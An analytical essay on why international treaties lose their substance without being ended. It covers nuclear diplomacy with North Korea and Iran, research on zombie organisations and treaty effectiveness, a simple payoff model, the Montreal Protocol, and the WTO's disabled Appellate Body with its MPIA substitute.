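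Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit between their three countries. Trump's officials had surprised many observers by pushing for talks there on nuclear reductions (Höller, *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*, 2026). After about 80 minutes, the leaders announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement contained no steps towards limits on nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

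Xi Jinping may have left slightly more room for talks than before. The Arms Control Association noticed that the statement he released before the meeting did not repeat China's demand for deep American and Russian cuts. But the omission may not have been a signal, and Kang reports that the demand has not changed.

The Eurasia Review opinion piece *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* argues that critics should compare the result with February, when the three governments had no joint channel. Kimball is less impressed, noting that the three already discuss nuclear matters with Britain and France in a forum that has existed since 2010 and has achieved nothing tangible on disarmament. His doubts seem justified so far, because the new dialogue had no start date and there were still no negotiations on limits in early December.

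Both earlier sets of talks had broken down over other disputes. The United States ended its nuclear dialogue with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine, and China declined to continue nuclear talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

### North Korea's unfinished notice

The NPT, in force since 1970, prohibits all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A member can learn much of what it needs for a bomb while complying with the treaty, and then leave with three months' notice.

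North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and in February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two more sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing American military exercises with South Korea and the agency's alleged bias. On 11 June, one day before the notice would have taken effect, it announced that it was suspending its withdrawal. In return the United States gave assurances against the threat or use of force and agreed to continue talks.

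North Korea then claimed a special status under which it belonged to the treaty but accepted only the inspections it chose. In the spring of 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had produced earlier. The United States considered bombing the site before former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and revived the talks.

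The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, a political commitment, in October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors, stay in the NPT and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. In exchange, it would receive two modern reactors that were less suited to making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. North Korea did not have to accept full inspections until a significant part of the reactor project was complete.

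The freeze went further than the NPT, which lets members run reactors and separate plutonium under inspection, and it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. Critics complained that North Korea was being rewarded for keeping a promise it had already made. They were partly right, since the NPT already required it to accept inspections. The threat to leave therefore weakened North Korea's compliance with the NPT but led to a second agreement that had substance.

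The second agreement collapsed in 2002. The United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT on 10 January 2003. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

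This argument is weak, because the notice period exists to give other governments time to respond to the events behind a withdrawal, and the events of 2003 were new. Helfer treats North Korea as having withdrawn, but the treaty's members have never formally agreed on its status. The legal question made little practical difference, since even a fresh notice would have run out by April 2003. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

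For almost ten years, North Korea believed it could complete its suspended withdrawal overnight. Other governments knew this when they negotiated with it, and had reason to fear that it would leave if they pressed for full inspections.

### The Iran deal decays without being in force

Iran reached an agreement with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union in July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent typical of nuclear weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. It also accepted closer inspections than the NPT required and limits on its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, the other governments lifted nuclear-related sanctions.

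The Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment, so the United States could leave without notice. Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's nuclear limits. European governments stayed in, but most large companies stopped trading with Iran to avoid American penalties. Iran was still accepting the limits but had lost most of what it had received in return.

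Iran complied for another year and then reduced its compliance in steps. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment. It started using more advanced centrifuges that September and resumed enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow in November. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer observe any limit on the number of its centrifuges. By April 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent and had stopped applying the additional inspection rules.

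Iran maintained throughout that it had not left the nuclear deal. It cited a paragraph that let a participant stop performing some or all of its commitments if the others seriously failed to perform theirs, and said it would resume performing its own if it got sanctions relief. Stopping in stages gave Iran more chances to bargain than leaving all at once, and at first carried less risk of punishment. The same incentives produced selective compliance with New START and the CFE Treaty, both legally binding, so it does not seem to matter much whether an agreement is binding.

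One part of the arrangement was binding. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 provided that if a participant complained of significant non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not keep the sanctions lifted by themselves. The United States tried to use this *snapback* procedure in 2020, but almost all the other Council members replied that it had lost the right when it left the deal.

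Britain, France and Germany had kept that right by staying in the deal, but it was due to expire on 18 October 2025. They started the procedure on 28 August and offered to delay it if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The governments did not agree, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, Russia and China said the move was invalid because the Europeans had not kept their own side of the deal.

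The snapback procedure was well designed to survive a veto, but it was an all-or-nothing threat. The Europeans hesitated for years to use it because it would probably destroy what was left of the deal, and their hesitation gave Iran room to take one limited step after another. The deadline for using the procedure then gave the Europeans a reason to act before they lost the option.

### Iran and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

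Iran is still a party to the NPT, but it has severely restricted inspections since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That month its parliament ordered the government to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. According to Mehr News Agency, 221 of the 223 members present voted in favour. The law makes renewed cooperation depend on respect for Iran's sovereignty, the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists, and its right to enrich uranium at home.

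The inspectors left Iran in early July. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the arrangement after UN sanctions returned. By January 2026 inspectors had visited undamaged sites but not the three that the United States had bombed. They could not confirm what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for several weapons if Iran enriched it further.

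After a second war began in late February 2026, more members of parliament called for Iran to leave the treaty. One of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, has said members registered at least ten withdrawal bills. In September, supporters sent a bill to the parliament's leadership, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Later that month, the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider leaving, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). In November, another senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

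Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that Ebrahim Azizi, chairman of parliament's national security committee, said in November that members could pass a withdrawal bill quickly but that the decision had to come from the state's leadership. Vestnik Kavkaza also reported that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said no such decision had been made and Iran would meet its obligations while it remained a party. His assurance is hard to reconcile with the 2025 law, because accepting inspections is one of those obligations.

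Iranians who favor withdrawal can argue, as North Korea could not in 1993, that membership in the treaty did not protect their country, because other countries bombed its nuclear sites while it was a member and the IAEA was inspecting them. But the agency had reported that questions about undeclared nuclear material in Iran had gone unanswered for years, and Iran had enriched uranium to a level for which it had little civilian need. Leaving would increase the suspicion that Iran wanted a bomb and might bring another attack.

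Iran's leaders therefore have reasons to leave the bills pending. The threat to withdraw gives them something to trade for sanctions relief or security guarantees, which they would lose by withdrawing. Other governments cannot rely on inspections to warn them if Iran starts to build a weapon, so they have to prepare much as they would if Iran had already withdrawn.

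## How common are empty agreements, and when do they arise?

The treaties described so far cannot show how often treaties become empty, because most are well known for having run into trouble. Nobody seems to have published a count of empty treaties, and one would be hard to make because there are more than 250,000 treaties and registers do not record whether parties carry them out. The closest evidence comes from studies of international organisations, whose meetings and staff are easier to count, and from a review of research on whether treaties achieve their aims.

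### Organisations that meet but make no progress

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 international economic organisations over the period 1948–2013, each with a secretariat, at least three members and a plan for free trade among them. She rated about 52 per cent as alive, 38 per cent as "zombies", which keep operating but make little progress towards their goals, and 10 per cent as dead. The percentages seem to combine ratings for every year, so the same organisation could count as alive in one decade and as a zombie in the next.

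To rate an organisation for a given year, Gray looked it up in the *Yearbook of International Organizations*. If the yearbook left it out or listed it as inactive, she rated it dead. If it was active, she compared the trade among its members with what a *gravity model* predicted. This model uses the size of two countries' economies, the distance between their capitals, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past to estimate how much they should trade. Suppose the model predicts that an organisation's members will trade $50 billion in goods. Gray would rate the organisation alive if they traded $55 billion and it met at least once that year, and a zombie if they traded only $45 billion.

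The test is lenient because a single meeting a year is enough, but it can also be harsh because it doesn't count useful work unrelated to trade. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975, never did much to free trade among its members, but it turned to security in 1990 and built what many observers consider the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Gray's ratings still agree closely with those of other researchers who measured the performance of economic organisations in different ways.

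She explains the differences mainly by the quality of the secretariat, which depends on having good officials and letting them make decisions. To estimate how easily each organisation could recruit, she used the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its own staff in the secretariat's host city. This pay can differ widely even between organisations with many of the same members. The Southern African Development Community is based in Gaborone, which carried no hardship pay, while the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa is in Lusaka, where the rate rose from 10 per cent in 1997 to 20 per cent in 2007. Organisations in cities with higher hardship pay, and those whose officials had little independence in practice, were less likely to be alive.

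The cause could run the other way, since governments that care little about an organisation have no reason to give its officials power. Gray replies that states rarely bother to found an organisation they expect to fail. She also points out that cities can change after they are chosen, as Georgetown, Guyana, did. It was fairly prosperous when the Caribbean Community's members chose it for their headquarters, but later became poor and violent. Her reply is good on location but weaker on independence, which governments can withhold at any time. Her results are also less clear for zombies than for living organisations. When she compared zombies with all other organisations, the link with officials' independence was not statistically significant.

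*Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, August 2026) sets out a revised framework with four categories: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. It compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past rather than with an outside standard such as predicted trade. An organisation stagnates if it keeps meeting but produces less, and declines if it meets less and produces less. The body that coordinated American aid to Europe after the Second World War stagnated in the late 1950s, when the aid had run out but its members still met. In 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which does economic research and reviews its members' policies.

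The new framework is better at detecting change over time, but it provides no new count, and Gray says it does not measure effectiveness. It could also miss one kind of empty treaty. If the two missile states still exchanged lists and inspectors while their armed forces relied on drones, the treaty would look alive because their meetings and activities would remain steady.

### Organisations that end

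Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 organisations of every kind created since 1815, of which 218, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist, as Debre and Dijkstra note in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2020). This is much higher than Gray's 10 per cent partly because it includes every organisation that ended over two centuries, whereas Gray's figure is a share of yearly ratings.

Many of those endings were not failures of cooperation. Debre and Dijkstra followed a sample of 150 organisations until 2014. By then 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and 9 had become part of another organisation, so about two fifths of those that ended had passed their work on. The study counted the other 89 as alive, but an organisation needed only three members, a secretariat and a full meeting once every ten years to qualify, so many of Gray's zombies would have counted too.

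None of these figures is a reliable estimate of the share of treaties that are empty. Gray says that agreements without a secretariat need different criteria, because they cost nothing to run. Members of an inactive organisation have a reason to close it, because they still pay for offices and salaries. A disused treaty has no such costs, so a larger share of treaties than of organisations might be empty. But many treaties deal with routine matters such as air routes or double taxation, and states have little reason to stop carrying them out. The share of empty treaties could therefore be well above or well below 38 per cent.

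### Do treaties achieve their aims?

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues at York University in Canada approached the question from the other end, by asking whether treaties have the effects their parties intended. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact, according to an account by one of them for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 of the studies gave their results in enough detail for the team to combine them statistically, as one of the researchers explained in Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*

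Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, according to the university's summary, *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022). Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. The researchers linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to the most harmful effects, including an increase in child labour. Poirier suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences if they don't comply.

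Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties more effective. Clauses on complaints, oversight or transparency showed no such link.

A treaty without a measurable effect may have been shallow from the start, rather than having lost its substance later. The review's findings also depend on which treaties researchers chose to study. Statistical methods work best when many states have joined a treaty and many others have not, so they are of little use for a treaty between two countries, such as New START.

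Gray's finding that many trade organisations are zombies is compatible with the good result for trade, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose an organisation's members would trade $30 billion without it, they now trade $45 billion, and the gravity model predicts $50 billion. The 50% increase would count as a success in a study of the agreement's effects, but Gray would rate the organisation a zombie because trade is below the predicted level. She also left out most trade agreements because they have no secretariat.

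### A model of staying in without performing

A simple model can show why a government might neither perform a treaty nor leave it. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a state gains 12 when the other parties perform and loses 10 when it performs itself. If it stays in the treaty but stops performing, it can expect to lose 4 through lost trust and retaliation. If it leaves, it loses 7 through blame and diplomatic damage, and it no longer gains the 12 because the other parties stop performing towards it.

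| The state's choice | Others perform | Others have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Perform | 12 − 10 = 2 | −10 |
| Stay but stop performing | 12 − 4 = 8 | −1 |
| Leave | −7 | −7 |

While the others perform, the state does best by staying in the treaty but no longer performing. If the others face the same choice, they stop performing too. The state then no longer receives the 12, but its penalty falls from 4 to 1, because governments that have stopped performing are badly placed to punish anyone else. It now loses 1 by staying in and would lose 7 by leaving, so it stays. The treaty stays in force, but nobody performs it, and every party is worse off than when they all did.

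If the parties ended the treaty together, each would gain only 1, moving from −1 to 0, and the government that proposed this might take much of the blame. This fits the behaviour of the governments that suspended the CFE Treaty without terminating it.

Better detection can change the outcome, but only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the expected penalty of 4 comes from a 25 per cent chance of being caught and a penalty of 16. If inspections raise the chance to 75 per cent, the expected penalty rises to 12. Staying in without performing then brings 0, less than the 2 from performing, so the state performs. But if the penalty is only 8, staying in without performing brings 4 even when detection is certain, which is still more than 2. This may help explain why Hoffman and his colleagues found a benefit from enforcement but not from transparency.

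Detection also has to improve before the other parties stop performing. Suppose they have already stopped and the penalty for being caught is only 4. Even certain detection would then reduce the payoff from staying in without performing to −4, which is still better than performing or leaving.

Making exit easier helps to clear away empty treaties, but it does not prevent treaties from becoming empty. Suppose the direct loss from leaving falls from 7 to 0.5. While the others perform, the state still prefers to stay in and stop performing, because it would also lose the 12 by leaving. Once the others have stopped too, it loses less by leaving than by staying, so it leaves.

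That changes if a state keeps the benefit after it leaves, as it would under a climate treaty, because lower emissions help everyone. With the original exit cost, leaving brings 12 − 7 = 5. If better detection has made breaking the treaty unattractive, the state will leave, because performing brings only 2. Strict inspections can therefore lead a state to leave a treaty when it would keep the benefits anyway.

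The table describes a single decision, but governments also have to think about later years. Suppose the others keep performing as long as the state does, and stop one year after it stops. Performing brings 2 every year. Stopping brings 8 in the first year and −1 in every later year. Both totals are 6 after three years, and from then on performing is better. If the others take two years to react, the totals are equal only after six years. Slow detection therefore makes it more tempting to break a treaty, especially for a government that does not expect to be in office for long.

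The model leaves out differences between the parties, which can matter a great deal. Pakistan, for example, has no water to withhold from India. The model also takes the burden of performing and the size of the penalty as given, so it cannot explain why the burden grows or why the penalty is too small.

### Which explanations fit the cases?

Research on treaties and organisations suggests several possible causes of empty agreements. Power may shift between the parties, domestic politics may turn against the agreement, the text may be too hard to amend, verification may be too weak, or the bargain may have been shallow from the start. The law professor Jide Nzelibe adds a less obvious possibility, that the treaty met too little opposition when states negotiated it. The table gives a rough judgement of how well these explanations fit six treaties.

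| Treaty | Explanations it supports | Explanations it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg-Briand Pact | Too little opposition; low expectations from the start | Weak verification, since the invasions were public |
| CFE Treaty | Shift in power; rigid amendment | Weak verification; shallow bargain |
| Indus Waters Treaty | Rigid amendment | Weak verification, since India announced that it was stopping |
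| New START | None strongly: Russia mainly cited the war in Ukraine | Weak verification; shallow bargain; too little opposition |
| Kyoto Protocol | Domestic politics; rigid amendment | Too little opposition |
| Montreal Protocol, which kept its substance | Rigid amendment, since its limits were easy to change | Too little opposition |

The CFE Treaty fits the power-shift explanation well, because it balanced two blocs and one of them dissolved. In *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that outside shocks are a leading cause of organisations' deaths. But Debre and Dijkstra found no link between an organisation's death and either war between its members or a yearly measure of how military and economic strength was spread among them. They think shocks mainly threaten small organisations. Only four organisations in their sample with more than 50 staff had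 died, including the League of Nations and the Soviet bloc's economic council, and it took the Second World War and the end of the Cold War to end those two. In *The Death of Major International Organizations*, they later looked for every major organisation that had died since 1815. They found 21, and major organisations had died at a much lower rate than minor ones.

This measure of power may miss what matters most for some treaties. The former Warsaw Pact countries that joined NATO changed sides without suddenly becoming stronger, and a general index of strength would hardly reflect that switch.

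Domestic politics explains some failures to join or ratify treaties better than it explains later collapses. It kept the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol and the nuclear test ban, and the Uppsala researchers suspected it mattered more than treaty design. It explains less about New START, which Russia's president suspended after his parliament had approved it. Debre and Dijkstra found that neither falling national income nor members' level of democracy predicted the death of international organisations. They did not test whether nationalist governments made it more likely.

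The CFE, Indus and Kyoto agreements were all hard to update. The CFE Treaty's update needed ratification by all thirty parties, changes to the Indus treaty need the other side's consent, and the Kyoto amendment waited eight years for 144 acceptances. Debre and Dijkstra found that organisations with amendment clauses ceased to exist about as often as those without. This is weak evidence against the importance of amendment rules, because they recorded only whether a founding treaty had an amendment procedure or an end date, not how hard the procedure was to use. A treaty that all thirty parties must agree to change would count as flexible. Still, governments that cannot agree on an update may have a deeper disagreement that no procedure would solve.

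The cases provide much less evidence that weak verification empties agreements. Russia deliberately ended thorough inspections under the CFE Treaty and New START, and India stopped sending river data after deciding not to meet its obligations. In each case the loss of verification was part of the emptying rather than its cause. These governments also announced what they were doing, so in the model's terms the chance of detection was already 100 per cent. The penalty was too small to deter them. Detection may matter more where cheating is easy to hide, as when North Korea concealed part of its plutonium production.

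### Shallow bargains

The best-known argument that many agreements are shallow comes from a 1996 article by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. They argued that states usually comply with treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that treaties change behaviour. An agreement that requires burdensome changes needs stronger enforcement to keep states from cheating.

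The model gives the same result. If performing costs the state 1 instead of 10, it gets 11 from performing and 8 from stopping, and a modest penalty is enough to keep it performing. If performing costs 10, the penalty must be above 10. Deep agreements are therefore more likely to become empty, while shallow ones can run smoothly for decades without achieving much. This fits one of Gray's statistical models, in which organisations that planned closer economic integration were more likely to be dead.

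But shallowness cannot explain why the CFE Treaty and New START lost much or all of their substance, since both had required real sacrifices. Shallowness matters more when counting empty agreements, because a careless count would include shallow ones and overstate how often working treaties lose their substance.

### Are treaties weaker when nobody fought over them?

Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, argues that treaties with overwhelming support at the start are more fragile than treaties that governments approved after a hard political fight, because they have no organised group ready to defend them if someone later attacks them. A fight creates such a group by driving away less committed supporters and giving the rest experience of working together.

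Nzelibe mainly compares trade agreements with investment treaties. Trade agreements set exporters against industries that want protection, and they often pass by narrow margins. The exporters then have a strong interest in keeping them. Each country also has a good reason to stay, because its partners can raise tariffs if it breaks the rules. Investment treaties, which promise not to seize foreigners' property without compensation, often pass almost without opposition, because nobody knows in advance who will bear the cost. Their benefits are spread over many investors, who are hard to organise. The obligations are also less equal than they look, because a rich country's own laws often protect foreign property already, so the treaty mainly restricts poorer countries. When tribunals began to rule against governments, several withdrew or renegotiated. He sees a similar pattern in the backlash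 of some African governments against the International Criminal Court.

The argument about organised defenders is convincing, but the claim about consensus is less so. Nzelibe limits his argument to treaties that courts can enforce, so arms control tests only how far it extends. The US Senate approved the Kellogg-Briand Pact by 85 votes to 1, which fits his view. It approved New START by only 71 to 26 after a long fight, but that did not keep Russian bases open to inspectors. Domestic defenders can restrain only their own government, and a treaty can fail because of what another government does.

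His example of a sturdy agreement has also weakened since he wrote. In December 2019 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals, because the United States had blocked appointments. Exporters who had fought for the trade system failed to save the Appellate Body. The organisation's other rules continued to operate, so the agreement eroded rather than becoming empty.

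In the CFE, Indus and New START cases, a government stopped carrying out the treaty during a dispute over something else. This is the most obvious feature the cases share, but none of these explanations includes it and the statistical studies do not test for it. The six treaties were chosen because they are useful examples, so they cannot show how much each cause contributes. They are better at casting doubt on an explanation, as they do with weak verification, than at proving one.

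### How the Montreal Protocol kept its substance

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects the earth from ultraviolet light. It is the clearest example of a treaty that kept constraining its parties as the science and technology changed. At first it required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals responsible, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties decided to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline for developed countries from 2000 to 1996.

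They could do this quickly because Article 2 of the Protocol lets the parties tighten limits on chemicals it already covers through *adjustments*, which individual states do not need to ratify. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they cannot, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. The Kyoto Protocol had no such procedure for new targets.

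In practice the parties have usually reached consensus, but the possibility of a vote makes it harder for one government to hold up a change. Debre and Dijkstra similarly found that organisations that decided by majority vote had a high risk of ceasing to exist in their first ten years or so, but after that were more likely to survive than those that needed consensus.

The Protocol succeeded for other reasons besides adjustments. Chemical companies developed substitutes, which made it cheaper to comply and gave some of them a commercial interest in stricter limits. In the model, if the cost of performing falls from 10 to 3, a country gets 9 from performing and 8 from stopping, so it keeps performing. The Protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which makes leaving more expensive, and since the early 1990s a fund has helped developing countries pay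 for the change. A treaty with the same adjustment procedure but no substitutes might have become empty too.

The Montreal Protocol's first cuts were shallower for the United States than they seemed, because it had already banned most uses of CFCs in aerosol sprays in 1978. But eliminating CFCs from refrigerators, air conditioners and foam worldwide went much further than most governments had planned in 1987.

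The Protocol also counts against Nzelibe's claim, since the US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. His reasoning about defenders still helps explain what happened afterwards, because the companies that sold substitutes had an interest in supporting the treaty. They seem to have gained that interest from the treaty and the market it created, without first winning a fight in the Senate.

The Montreal Protocol's limits still mattered three decades after it was signed. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within a few years. Because nobody had declared this production, independent detection made a difference, unlike in the arms control cases.

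But adjustments apply only to chemicals that the treaty already lists. To reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, the parties needed a formal amendment. They adopted it in Kigali in 2016, and it entered into force in 2019, but only for the states that had ratified it. A party that has not ratified it must still keep to the limits on CFCs but has no obligation under the Protocol to reduce hydrofluorocarbons.

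## Is an empty agreement better than none?

Few treaties have an adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's. When a treaty without one loses its substance, its parties usually leave it in force, if only because ending it takes effort and may attract blame. Whether this is wise depends on the treaty's remaining benefits and its drawbacks. This section tests the arguments against the experience of the World Trade Organization's disabled appeals court and the Western European Union, a defence organisation that its members neglected for about a decade and then revived.

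### The case for keeping it

A treaty in force gives governments and courts a standard for judging what a state does. If the Indus treaty had ended, for example, Pakistan would have had a much weaker claim that India was acting unlawfully. India rejected the arbitrators' ruling, but a clear breach can still help the injured state win support from others.

An agreement can also keep officials talking through its commission or regular conferences, but these talks often stop early, as they did under New START and the Indus treaty.

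Trained staff and long runs of data are harder to replace than meetings. The test ban's monitoring network took decades to build, and restoring it after a closure would mean finding the experts again as well as the equipment.

Perhaps the most practical argument for keeping an empty treaty in force is that governments can revive it without ratifying it again. Until New START expired in February 2026, Russia and the United States could have restarted inspections as soon as they both agreed to. Until then, they also kept roughly to its numerical limits. A replacement treaty would now need 67 votes in the US Senate.

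### The case for ending it

An empty agreement can mislead people who see only its legal status. In 1937 Eden said, correctly, that the Kellogg-Briand Pact still bound Britain, but a listener could have found this more reassuring than the facts justified. Specialists are harder to mislead, since they notice when data stop arriving. The danger is greater when everyone complies with limits that no longer matter, because there is no breach to notice.

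Another objection is that the agreement may restrain only the states that keep their word. NATO's members could keep observing the CFE Treaty at little risk after Russia suspended it, because they were well below its limits. A state that is near its limit, or near the violator, risks more by complying. Poland stopped applying the treaty to Belarus, which it borders, eight months before NATO's general suspension.

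When a breach goes unpunished, governments may also come to expect smaller penalties for breaking other treaties. This harm is real, but ending the treaty would not punish the offender either, and it would remove the rule that the offender is breaking. The argument therefore supports stronger penalties more than it supports termination.

Finally, an old agreement can block a better one. A party that benefits from the existing text can refuse to replace it, as either Hungary or Slovakia could under their Danube treaty. But the Kyoto Protocol stayed in force without stopping governments from negotiating the Paris Agreement and moving their efforts to it.

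### A court without judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT in 1995, settles trade disputes in two stages. A panel rules first, and the losing side may appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. Every WTO member must consent to each appointment. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), describes how the seats emptied as terms expired from June 2017. The United States blocked replacements, so by December 2019 the Appellate Body had only one member left, whose term ended late in 2020.

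The United States complains that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to. It also objects that the body treated its own past rulings as precedents and took on new cases before clearing its backlog.

The vacancies let a losing government block a ruling by appealing it, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". A panel's report becomes binding when the WTO's members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt it. They do so almost automatically, because only a consensus against the report can stop them, and the winner would have to join that consensus. But if the loser appeals, the members can't adopt the report until the appeal ends, and no one is there to hear the appeal. Without adoption, the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate with tariffs.

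The United States did this in February 2026. Its Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave extra tax credits to renewable energy projects that used enough American steel, iron and components, and China brought a WTO complaint in March 2024. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) recounts that the United States did not dispute that the credits broke WTO rules. It relied on an exception for measures that protect public morals, and said it was responding to unfair foreign practices.

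The panel rejected this defence on 30 January. It found that American officials had promoted the credits on economic grounds, and that a project using foreign steel still got the basic credit. The rule on steel also excluded suppliers in allied countries, which the United States had not accused of anything immoral. Less than a month later the United States appealed to the body whose members it had refused to appoint.

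Many disputes have ended up in the same position. The WTO counted appeals pending in 25 disputes at the end of 2022. The encyclopedia entry *Appellate Body*, citing the WTO, lists 32 panel rulings appealed into the void by April 2025. Losing governments could have let members adopt the panels' reports, but they have generally chosen to appeal, according to IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*.

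The WTO agreements have become empty in a different way from the CFE Treaty and New START, under which a government stopped carrying out the rules. The WTO's rules on tariffs, subsidies and discrimination all still stand, but the body that made rulings on them final does not work. A government can break a rule, lose the case and still avoid a binding decision.

### The substitute

In March 2020 the European Union, China and fourteen other WTO members agreed on a replacement for use among themselves, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It uses Article 25 of the WTO's existing dispute rules, which lets the parties to a case choose arbitration, so nobody had to ratify a new treaty.

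WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* describes how appeals work under the arrangement. The arrangement is a political commitment, so two participants in a dispute sign a separate agreement to arbitrate any appeal. The panel then hears the case as usual. Shortly before the panel circulates its final report to all WTO members, either party can have the panel suspend its work, and then has 20 days to appeal. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, issue an award within 90 days. Because the parties agreed in advance to accept the award, it binds them without a vote, and the winner can use the WTO's ordinary enforcement rules.

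By March 2026 the MPIA had 61 participants, counting the EU and its 27 member states separately. The list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) includes China, the EU, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, India or Indonesia. When the United Kingdom joined in 2025, the participants accounted for 57.6 per cent of world trade.

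MPIA arbitrators have decided only two appeals. In the first, over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, they ruled largely for the EU. In the second, between the EU and China over intellectual property, they reversed parts of the panel's decision. The EU and Türkiye also used Article 25 to arbitrate a dispute over medicines in 2022, although Türkiye does not belong to the MPIA.

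The MPIA has had only two appeals in six years. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argued in March 2026 that the participants' promise not to appeal into the void is a better measure of the MPIA's success, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. Some evidence supports her view. Costa Rica accepted a ruling on Mexican avocados without appealing, and the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc found that MPIA members have imposed fewer trade barriers on one another. But governments that chose to join may have been more inclined to follow the rules anyway.

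### Has the damaged system been worth keeping?

In the autumn of 2026 Okonjo-Iweala called it a "myth" that the WTO's dispute system does not function, though she accepted that concerns about appeals were justified. Members had brought 55 new cases since the Appellate Body stopped working, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). They brought 13 in 2025, up from 10 the year before (MLex, *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says*, 2026). Governments would hardly bring these cases if they thought a panel's ruling was worthless, and IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* likewise treats their confidence in panels as a sign that the damage is smaller than people often claim.

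Still, WTO members use the dispute system much less than they did before the breakdown. The WTO numbers its disputes in order, and a case that Brazil took to a meeting in November 2026 was number 646. About 590 of those disputes date from the 25 years before the breakdown, or roughly 24 a year, compared with about 8 a year since. The pandemic and other causes may explain part of the drop.

The remaining cases do produce some results. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves. The rules therefore still give governments a basis for negotiation. The legal standard was also useful in the case of the American tax credits, because the United States accepted that it had departed from the rules and had to look for an excuse.

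Naidu draws a harsher lesson from the same case, arguing that the ban on favouring domestic products now restrains only countries too weak to keep breaking it. She says this makes American demands for tighter rules on other countries' subsidies hard to take seriously. This is the argument that countries come to face few consequences for breaking the rules, and the Appellate Body is probably the best evidence for it.

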